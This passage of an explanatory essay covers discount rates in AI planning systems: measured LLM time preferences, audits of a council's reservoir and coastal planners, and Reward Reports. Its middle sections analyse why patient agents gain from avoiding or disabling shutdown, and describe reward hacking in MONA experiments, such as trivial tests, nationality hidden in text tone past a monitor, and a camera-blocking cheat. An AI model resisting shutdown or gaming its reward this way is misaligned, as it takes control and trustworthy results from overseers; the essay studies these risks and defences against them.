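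Even the steadier models' choices reveal little about their discount rates. The smallest late payment, $100,000, represents growth of about 18% a year from the $20,000 available in six months, so choosing it shows only that a model's rate is below about 18%. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 payment 63% of the time and always chose late payments of $300,000 or more. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 3% rate would require a late payment of about $25,000. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also have successors, whose preferences may differ.

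### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the part of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determines such choices. They copied the activity of one internal component from a run on one question into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. They also used less direct methods. The results pointed to the second half of the model's 36 layers (the successive stages through which it processes text), especially layer 24.

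Within these layers, the model represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. As it begins its reply, this detail collapses into a choice between the short and the long term, so its answers reflect much less information about time than it has.

The researchers then shifted the model's activity in a direction associated with long-term answers, a technique called steering. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose by a factor of 3.4. A model that had been equally likely to give either answer would then give the long-term one 77% of the time. In open-ended text, steering toward the long term produced advice about strategy, and steering the opposite way produced advice about urgent problems. Stronger steering made the writing worse.

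A council could not use steering to set a discount rate of 3%, because it makes long-term answers more or less likely without tying them to any rate. The researchers call their evidence for steering suggestive, and they tested it on only one small model. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), reports that wording and steering also shifted models' choices. This worked better in simple games than in a job-search task, where the discount factors inferred from accepted and rejected offers were less consistent.

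Further training may give more exact control. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied attitudes to risk instead of time. They asked 12 models to choose between investments and found that all were averse to risk, but to different degrees. They then trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. If the same method worked for time, a developer could train a model to a council's δ, but would have to retrain it if a new council chose a different δ.

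Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This affects the choice only when the original options are close in value. The barrier narrowly fails under Freeman and Groom's schedule, so adding an inferior option to the shortlist could change a model's recommendation.

### From private money to public projects

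Even a perfect measurement of how a model chooses between $1,000 now and a larger sum later would not show how much it values later welfare. Someone who can borrow and save at 5% should prefer $1,060 next year to $1,000 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the larger sum and spend more today. A sensible answer therefore depends on interest rates as well as patience, and may also allow for inflation or the chance that the payment never arrives.

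A language model choosing between money now and money later doesn't receive or spend either sum, so its answer may just imitate what people write. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models' values resemble one another because the models share training text. This could also explain why larger models discount hyperbolically, since people often do and larger models may imitate people better.

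The questions also concern one recipient at two dates, while the council's barrier would use present residents' money to protect later ones. To measure δ between generations, researchers would have to ask models to choose between benefits to different people at different times, such as preventing 10 deaths 50 years from now or 40 deaths 200 years from now. Mazeika and colleagues already have a suitable method, which they used to infer from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they tested time preference only with money.

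In none of these experiments does a model appraise a public project, so they can't show which discount rate it would use or whether it would state it. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the council's situation. In that study, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocated social budgets for Spain and Germany. The paper says there are few systematic studies of how models allocate public resources. Dividing a budget doesn't require a discount rate, though a model that favours pensions over schools may be favouring earlier benefits. The paper also cites research in which people who used a biased model shifted their decisions about public spending towards its position, largely without realising it. A model's unstated time preference could influence councillors in the same way.

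The discount rate a model uses in an appraisal could be unrelated to its choices about private money. It may enter Britain's old 3.5% rate from memory, even if it would take $31 today over $620 next week. Those choices are more relevant to the covering note, where the model recommends an option in words and no official rate applies.

A company could address this in its behaviour specification, a published document that describes how its models should act. But a general instruction to consider long-term interests would not be enough, because it could refer to a user's own later life or to people not yet born. It also wouldn't determine δ, since a planner using zero and one using 1.5% could both claim to care about the future but disagree about the barrier.

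The experiments by Mazyaki and colleagues also suggest that a general instruction may have little effect, or even the opposite of the intended effect. A company could instead write a precise δ into its specification, but it would be making a choice that belongs to the council. A more useful rule would require the model to apply the rate its principals have set and, if they have not set one, to state the rate it uses and the source of that rate.

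## Patience and human control of the system

When a language model writes a covering note, councillors still make the decision. An agent that runs the reservoir acts on its own calculations, which can include the chance that officials will switch it off. The more weight the agent gives to distant reward, the more it stands to lose from a shutdown. A low discount rate can therefore be right for valuing the council's options but risky for the agent to use in its own planning.

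### What staying in operation is worth

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple way to calculate how much an agent loses from the risk of shutdown. The agent earns a reward of r at every step until people shut it down, and nothing afterwards. With no risk of shutdown, its future is worth r/(1 − γ), where γ is its discount factor. If people shut it down with probability p at each step, its future is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The difference is the most value it would give up to remove the risk.

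Suppose the reservoir system acts daily and has a 0.1% chance of shutdown each day, or about 31% a year. The table gives the values in days of reward.

| Daily γ | Implied annual rate | Value without shutdown risk | Value with shutdown risk | Gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 3,800% | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| 0.99992 | 3% | 12,300 | 925 | 11,400 |
| 0.99997 | 1% | 36,700 | 974 | 35,700 |

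If disabling the off switch took time and effort that would otherwise earn the system 100 days' reward, it would not be worth doing with γ at 0.99. At the council's 3% discount rate, the system would gain more than a hundred times the reward it gave up.

These figures assume that the reward stops at shutdown. A designer could instead reward the system for low flood damage in the valley, whoever runs the reservoir. A shutdown would then reduce its reward only by the difference between its own results and its successor's. But if the system expected its successor to earn 10% less, removing the risk of shutdown would still be worth about 1,100 days' reward at a 3% discount rate.

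The council chose 3% to weigh later residents' benefits against present costs. An agent that plans at 3% also uses that rate to decide how much to spend on remaining in charge, which the council did not intend.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

Saklakov's formulas take the reward as given. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what optimal agents would do under many different reward functions. They define the POWER of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the highest total discounted reward an agent can get from that state. They leave out the reward for the state itself, and they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

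In a small example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 because the agent has to accept the reward there. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two random rewards.

A different example shows the effect of γ. Suppose the reservoir system can accept shutdown or pass through standby to any of 99 operating modes, where it stays. Each state has a different reward, and we count every way of distributing the rewards among the states. With γ at zero, the system compares only shutdown and standby, so it accepts shutdown in half the cases. With γ close enough to 1, only the final state matters, so the system accepts shutdown only if shutdown has the highest reward of the 100 permanent states, which happens in 1% of cases.

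Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for every γ, but only in environments with a strict symmetry, where one action leads to a copy of all the futures that another offers, and perhaps more. Their broader result, that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, applies to agents that maximise average reward, the case of γ = 1. They show that an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they leave open whether such actions also tend to be optimal at those values of γ. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

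A short horizon may not fully remove an AI system's tendency to seek power. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), greedy policies may gather short-term power, while policies with a discount factor γ near 1 may gather long-term power.

### How far the theorems reach

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. They also had no formal account of when an agent seeking POWER would disempower others.

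In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems lend little support to fears of an AI takeover. POWER is an agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it has, which might include saving the whales. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

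Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose that instead of one shutdown state, the agent could enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that it can never leave and in which it counts sheep. If the reservoir system's Dreamland had 990 states, the same counting method would imply that a patient agent enters it in 91% of cases. Either adding Dreamland is an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are nearly identical and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but if it is right, we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states.

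Training does not make all reward functions equally likely. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have had values that favoured robbing her, but it was not just luck that they didn't. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad raises the same objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They showed that if the discount factor γ is high enough, swapping the rewards of two states turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that opposes it. To conclude that agents will probably resist shutdown, they assume that training reveals nothing about rewards in states the agent has not visited. Thorstad replies that modern systems do generalise from experience, if imperfectly.

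These criticisms weaken the claim that patient agents will resist shutdown whatever their goals. They do not affect the figures for the reservoir system, because those figures come from a known reward rather than a count of possible rewards.

### What a patient agent would pay

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, starts from conditions on an agent's preferences instead of counting reward functions. The agent can compare any two prospects, its preferences are transitive, and its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. It is also indifferent between two histories if it achieves its goals equally well at each step and is shut down at the same time in both.

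Thornley proves that an agent which meets these conditions and is even slightly patient will sometimes accept worse results now to prevent or cause a shutdown later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. Suppose an agent wants to discover facts and would rather discover 101 tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down at once and running for one more step without discovering anything. It must then prefer discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and then shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to postpone shutdown by one step. If it discounts by a constant factor γ, it would give up to 60 facts when γ is 0.6 and up to 99 when γ is 0.99.

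Developers could train the agent to dislike interfering with its off switch, but Thornley doubts that this would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and a patient agent would devote more resources to finding others. The dislike could also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

Thorstad's main reply is that if people urgently ask an agent to shut down, it should think it more likely that continuing will do serious harm, and that an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to obey. Thorstad directs this reply at another of Thornley's theorems, which assumes that agents are indifferent to whether they have tried to interfere with the switch. The reply is good if the agent cares about the harm, but a reservoir system whose reward counts only water delivered and flood damage has no such reason to stop.

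Thornley considers training impatient agents promising, but notes that impatience makes them less useful. The approach also works only if an agent that interferes with human control always loses more reward than it would be willing to give up. For the reservoir system, the loss must exceed 9 days' reward when γ is 0.99, but 11,400 days' reward when the discount rate is 3%.

In a post also called *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes creating agents with no preference between histories of different lengths. Such agents violate the condition that the agent can compare any two prospects. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where the agents choose at random between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that they do so even when a longer run would achieve far more.

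### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A system trained to ignore later reward would have no reason to give up reward now to keep running longer, but it would also never repair a floodgate, because the benefit comes later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a solution called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For each action, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training increases only the total for that step, as if γ were zero. The overseer has to judge whether the action looks useful without using its actual results.

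MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. In some hacks, an early action sets up a later reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now. When γ is zero, Saklakov's two formulas also give the same value, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding a later shutdown. The MONA experiments did not test shutdown avoidance.

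In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs could pass. The MONA version earned less measured reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each one from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary system learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor did not detect it. MONA scored about as high as a system could without using nationality.

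The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole while a camera records. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, from the released data, that the ordinary system cheated in 91.5% of runs. The MONA system never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs. Farquhar and colleagues also found that cheating became more likely as they lengthened the training horizon.

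MONA rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA agents can still outperform their overseers, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

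### Separating the valuation from the agent's horizon

The council could use the same method to keep its low discount rate without giving the reservoir system a long horizon. People, or a model they have approved, would score each proposed action, discounting its long-term effects at 3%, and the system would be trained to maximise only its score for the current step. Suppose a £50,000 repair to a floodgate prevents £200,000 of damage in 20 years. Preventing that damage is worth about £111,000 today, so the repair scores about £61,000 and the system carries it out, even with γ at zero.

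The reward for each action represents its long-run value, as in Pitis's example with γ at zero, but here an overseer forecasts that value. The short horizon is meant to keep people in control, which was not the purpose of the low discount factors that Jiang and colleagues used in training.

The quality of the results then depends on the forecast. Nobody can review every hourly gate movement, so the council would need an approval model for routine actions. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with a trained one, the best version still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so too little training may explain much of the drop in performance.

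Engineers can shift some of the planning back to the agent by letting it optimise over a fixed number of steps and using approval to account for what comes later. This can compensate for a poor forecast, but it also leaves more room for multi-step hacks.

The separation can fail if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, and the system again learned to signal nationality through tone. A council would want to correct its approval model when forecasts turn out wrong. If it automatically rewards the actions that preceded good figures, it will gradually recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

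An approval model could also restore the incentive to avoid shutdown. If it predicts that the valley will flood less with the current system in charge, it may give a high score to an action that makes the system harder to switch off. The council would have to exclude such actions from automatic approval and decide on them itself.

Large steps are another weakness, because MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only a single step. A gate movement is easy to check, but if one step is drafting a 30-year investment plan, the system can hide a great deal in it. It can also gain approval by being persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain its actions before the overseer scores them, which might keep the overseer from rejecting some good but unfamiliar ideas, but they warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely.

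Finally, short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted system. Language models, for example, are trained to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A model may also have acquired long-term aims before this training, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it could then pursue hacks that the training never rewarded.

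## How to find out which rate a system applies

A council's planning system passes up a benefit now in favour of a different one in ten years. It may discount at 3% a year and value the later benefit, before discounting, at 1.35 times the earlier one, or it may discount at 7% and value it at twice the earlier one. Either would explain the choice, because a ten-year delay divides a benefit's value by 1.34 at 3% and by 1.97 at 7%. An auditor who sees only this choice can't tell which rate the system applies, even if the system repeats it a thousand times.

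### Why choices alone do not reveal the rate

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to infer people's patience from decisions about schooling, work and retirement. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) considered an observer who knows how often the decision maker picks each option in each situation, and how one situation leads to the next. The observer can assume any discount factor, any pattern of random influences on choice, and any values for one reference option. Magnac and Thesmar proved that exactly one set of values for the other options will then reproduce the observed choices. Every discount factor, including zero, therefore fits the data equally well.

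For example, suppose a system repairs a worn floodgate 73% of the time. The odds of a repair are about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is 1. In the standard model of such choices, this logarithm equals the difference in value between repairing and not repairing. If a repair improves next year's position by 3 units and nothing later matters, then

1 = immediate effect of the repair + 3γ

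If γ is 0.97, the repair must cause an immediate loss of 1.91 units. If γ is 0.5, the immediate loss must be 0.5 units. If γ is zero, the repair must bring an immediate gain of 1 unit, perhaps because the system's designers reward it for completing jobs. An auditor who doesn't know the immediate effect can't rule out any of these three values of γ.

### What narrows the answer

The auditor needs something that changes the future consequences of a choice without changing the immediate ones. Economists call the assumption that something does this an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, give an example from American prescription insurance. Patients paid 25% of additional costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription cost the patient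 the same at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, but at $2,400 the patient was much closer to paying full price. Patients who ignore the future cut back only after they cross the $2,510 threshold, while forward-looking patients who are near it late in the year cut back earlier.

Even a valid exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible discount rate. In a numerical example by Abbring and Daljord, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. If each step lasted a year, these would be discount rates of 194% and 5.3%. Both fit because a decision maker who cares little about the future but has a lot at stake in it can respond as strongly as one who cares more but has less at stake.

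Abbring and Daljord prove that, below any cut-off short of 1, only finitely many discount factors can fit the data. This helps less with a public system that has daily steps, because its plausible discount factors all lie very close to 1. In some problems only one discount factor fits, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, or when to replace a part so that its earlier wear no longer matters. Combining several exclusion restrictions can also identify the true factor, since it has to satisfy all of them.

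If a system is biased towards the present, an observer has to work out both the extra weight it gives the present and its ordinary discounting. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this requires at least two exclusion restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) uses assumptions about the shape of the payoffs instead of exclusion restrictions.

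Economists have to find suitable variation in the world, but an auditor with access to an AI system can create it by entering invented cases. Let v be the value the system puts on each pound of the later benefit, and D(t) its discount factor for a delay of t years. If the system has to give up C now, the smallest later benefit it will accept is

B(t) = C / (v × D(t))

The auditor doesn't know v, but it cancels out when the auditor compares two delays:

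B(20) / B(10) = D(10) / D(20)

This ratio is 1.34 if the system discounts at 3% and 1.97 if it discounts at 7%, so moving the later benefit from year 10 to year 20 distinguishes between the two explanations. The method works only if v doesn't change with the date, so the test cases should specify the same prices, incomes and probability of success at every delay.

### Inferring values with the wrong discount factor

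A council might also want a system to learn what its experienced engineers care about from their past decisions. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it infers a reward function from behaviour. It usually requires an assumed discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny error in that factor can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

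Their explanation uses a choice between two routes to the same place. Suppose the engineers can replace a pump at once or run a trial first. Take any reward function, add γ₁x to the reward for starting the trial, and subtract x from the reward for moving on from the trial to the replacement. For someone with a discount factor of γ₁, the two changes cancel out and behaviour stays the same. For someone with a factor of γ₂, the value of the trial changes by

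(γ₁ − γ₂) × x

If the factors are 0.97 and 0.96 and x is £100 million, the difference is £1 million, which is enough to reverse most decisions about a pump. If the error in the discount factor is smaller, x has to be larger to produce the same difference.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and 0.5 is roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions. A wrong assumption about how randomly people choose does not have this effect in the standard models.

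This is a worst case, and the council can exclude much of it because nobody values starting a pump trial at £97 million. If the council knows that x can't exceed £1 million, the error in the example is at most £10,000. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions may help, as long as the limits don't exclude the true one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also cite a 2021 experimental study in which the errors shrank as the model of behaviour became more accurate.

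If the engineers discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the right optimal policy, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. An auditor should therefore establish the discount factor from documents or controlled tests before trying to infer what a system or its teachers value.

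### Reading the settings and testing them

Suppose the council has set a constant rate of 3% and bought a system that plans coastal works month by month. The vendor's documents give a γ of 0.9975, steps of one month, simulations lasting 40 years, and a reward measured in pounds at constant prices. The implied annual rate is

0.9975^(−12) − 1 = 3.05%

The system appears to follow the council's instruction. The auditor should still ask whether anyone discounted the rewards before they reached the system, because the system would then discount them a second time.

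The auditor then enters invented projects that each cost £1 million now and bring one benefit later. The projects differ only in the date of the benefit. For each date, the auditor raises the benefit until the system accepts the project.

| Delay | Smallest benefit the declared rate should accept | Smallest benefit the system accepts | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £1.35 million | £1.72 million | 5.6% |
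| 20 years | £1.82 million | £2.95 million | 5.6% |
| 30 years | £2.46 million | £5.06 million | 5.6% |
| 50 years | £4.49 million | None | No finite rate |

The system clearly applies a higher discount rate than its documents suggest. The amounts in the third column exceed those in the second by 27% at ten years and 106% at thirty. If the system merely undervalued every benefit by the same proportion, that percentage would be constant.

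The training code explains the discrepancy. A programmer gave every simulated run a 0.2% chance of ending each month so that runs would vary in length, and nothing after the end of a run counted. The system therefore learned with an effective monthly factor of 0.9975 × 0.998, or about 0.9955, which implies a rate of 5.6% a year. The 40-year limit explains why the system rejects every benefit due in 50 years. An auditor without access to the code could have found both problems from the tests, but not their causes.

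Long delays make the test more precise. Raising the rate from 3% to 3.5% raises the smallest acceptable benefit by 5% for a ten-year delay and by 27% for a fifty-year delay. If the system's answers vary from run to run, the auditor should repeat each case and look for the benefit that the system accepts half the time. With a language model, the auditor should also vary the order of the options, since some models choose largely by position. A vendor could tune a system to pass a published set of cases, so each audit needs new ones.

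### Reversals and decisions that change

To check for reversals, the auditor adds the same delay to both options. The coastal system prefers £2 million in year 35 to £1 million in year 25. When the auditor delays both benefits by ten years, the system prefers £1 million in year 35 to £2 million in year 45, because year 45 is beyond its 40-year limit.

This switch doesn't prove that the system will abandon its plans, since a discount schedule tied to calendar dates could also produce it. So the auditor moves the system's clock forward five years and offers the second pair again, with the same calendar dates. If the 40-year window moves with the clock, the larger benefit now falls within it, and the system abandons its plan and chooses to wait, although neither benefit has changed.

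Next, the auditor finds out which real decisions the wrong rate has affected by recalculating the council's recent projects at 3% and comparing the results with the system's decisions. The break-even rate is the highest discount rate at which a project still covers its cost.

| Project | Cost now | Benefit | Break-even rate | Correct decision at 3% | System's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promenade repairs | £1 million | £1.3 million in 3 years | 9.1% | Accept | Accept |
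| New pumps | £2 million | £4 million in 15 years | 4.7% | Accept | Reject |
| Dune restoration | £1 million | £5 million in 50 years | 3.3% | Accept | Reject |
| Drainage outfall | £3 million | £9 million in 35 years | 3.2% | Accept | Reject |
| Sea wall extension | £5 million | £9 million in 30 years | 2.0% | Reject | Reject |

The system wrongly rejected three projects, which together have a net present value of about £0.9 million at the council's rate. Removing the random endings would correct its decisions on the pumps and the outfall, but correcting the decision on the dune restoration also requires a longer simulation.

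Repeating the calculation at 2% and 4% shows which decisions depend on the council's choice of rate. The outfall and the dunes would fail at 4%, while the pumps would pass at both rates. Freeman and Groom advise against putting results at other rates in an appraisal. The auditor can follow that advice by keeping these results in the audit file, where they are used to test the system rather than to promote a project.

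### Discounting hidden outside the discount factor

The auditor can express a simulation's time limit as a higher discount rate. At 3%, a benefit of £1 a year for ever is worth £33 today. If the simulation stops after 40 years, the benefit is worth £23, the same as at 4.3% with no time limit. If it stops after 20 years, the benefit is worth £15, the same as at 6.7% with no time limit.

If the engineers have corrected for the limit by estimating the value of the final state, the auditor should check that this estimate depends on the condition of the council's assets. If the system receives the same final value whether the sea defences are sound or about to collapse, it has no reason to maintain them in the last years of the simulation.

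When training runs are short, the auditor also has to find out how the engineers handled the end of a run. Some software gives no value to later years, while other software treats the end as an interruption and adds an estimate of the reward still to come. Two systems with the same γ and the same length of run can therefore differ greatly in how much weight they give to later rewards.

The reward may also leave out a long-term outcome. Suppose the coastal system ignores beach erosion due in 30 years, however severe the auditor makes it. The auditor can then test the same erosion due next year. If the system responds, it is discounting the later harm too heavily or not planning far enough ahead to count it. If it still doesn't respond, erosion is probably missing from its reward or its model of the coast, and changing γ won't help.

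### Reward Reports

An audit describes a system on one day, but engineers may retrain it the following week. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that its owners would update throughout the system's life. It covers the system's goal, the people it affects, its technical design, its test results and the plans for maintaining it. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from earlier documentation such as model cards, which describe a model at one point in time.

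The template includes the planning horizon but has no field for the discount factor. Gilbert and colleagues still give a factor of 0.999 per 0.2-second step in their hypothetical example of a system that smooths traffic at a Californian motorway exit. At that rate, a reward loses half its weight in a little over two minutes. They also write that a one-hour simulation has 1,800 steps, but an hour contains 18,000 steps of 0.2 seconds. A reader who calculated the step length from the 1,800 figure would get two seconds, and would think that a reward took 23 minutes to lose half its weight. An auditor should therefore recalculate the horizon instead of copying it from the document.

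The changelog in the example shows how engineers can discover a planning limit after a system is in use. The deployed system earns less reward than the simulation predicted. A review finds that the simulated 500-metre stretch of road was too short for stop-and-go waves to develop, so the engineers extend it to 800 metres. Later entries record that the system slows diesel vehicles and that residents of a neighbouring city have complained about new traffic. A controller that plans a few minutes ahead could not have planned for those complaints, so in the example the state's transport department and the two cities meet regularly to deal with them.

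For a public system, the council should add fields for the approved annual discount rate, the discount factor (γ) used in training and the length of each time step. It should also add fields for how simulated runs end, the value the system gives to the final state and the start date of any declining rate schedule.

Reward Reports have since become known, but there is little sign that public bodies use them. The project's front page links to a template and a guide for contributors but names no organisation that has adopted them. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces them to students. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which collects information about deployed AI agents, lists Reward Reports among existing kinds of documentation and adds that no equivalent framework existed for agentic systems.

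### What disclosure rules cover

No general law or standard on public-sector AI appears to require public bodies to disclose a system's discount rate. Gilbert and colleagues cite Canada's compulsory algorithmic impact assessment and the European Union's draft AI Act as rules that require documentation, but object that such frameworks leave specific design decisions open to interpretation and often assume that a system won't change after its release.

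The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 comes closer than most rules to requiring disclosure of the rate. Providers of high-risk systems must document what a system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its parameters. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering γ and the length of the simulation, but the Act doesn't name either. The documentation is also meant for the authorities rather than the public, and a system that only drafts investment appraisals may not count as high-risk. British government departments are asked to publish a tool's purpose, data and risks under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but the version in use in 2025 has no field for time preference.

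The council's contract with the vendor should require the vendor to hand over the settings, report any change to them and allow an auditor to run test cases. Without these terms, the council may not have the information when a resident asks for it.

### Approving and revising the rate

Someone who answers to the public should approve the rate for judging results. Where a finance ministry has prescribed one, the council should confirm that the system uses it. Engineers can choose the training γ, but a named official should sign off on the conversion to an annual rate and the tests that check it. Neither the vendor nor the manager of a project the system will assess should have that role.

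The discount rate needs reviewing less often than the software. In the traffic example by Gilbert and colleagues, the transport department and the cities meet every six weeks and retrain the system after each meeting. This makes sense for a controller whose effects appear within weeks, but reviewing the discount rate that often would unsettle long-term plans and give people repeated chances to change it for a favoured project. The council could review the rate every five years, as the British Treasury has promised to do, and repeat the technical tests whenever engineers retrain the system or change its step length, reward or simulation.

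Some events should prompt an earlier review of the rate, such as a new official rate or a newly elected council with a different view of δ. The traffic example similarly lists events that would reopen its report, including collisions, new laws and a large change in the vehicles using the road.

Anyone who knows the break-even rates can pick a discount rate that produces the list of projects they want. In the coastal example, raising the rate from 3% to 3.5% would remove the outfall and the dunes but keep the pumps. The council should therefore fix the rate before it sees the projects, and apply any later change to every undecided project at once. It should also publish a list of the decisions each change reverses, so that councillors and residents can see who gains.

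Even if the rate is fixed, a manager could make a project look better by lengthening the simulation, raising the value of the final state, or forecasting that the benefits will arrive sooner. For example, moving the sea wall's £9 million benefit from year 30 to year 19 would make the project pass at 3%. The council should approve the simulation settings together with the rate, and someone independent of the project should check the forecast dates. The system should also log every run, including those not submitted, because a manager who tries twenty combinations of settings and submits the most favourable one has in effect chosen the discount rate.
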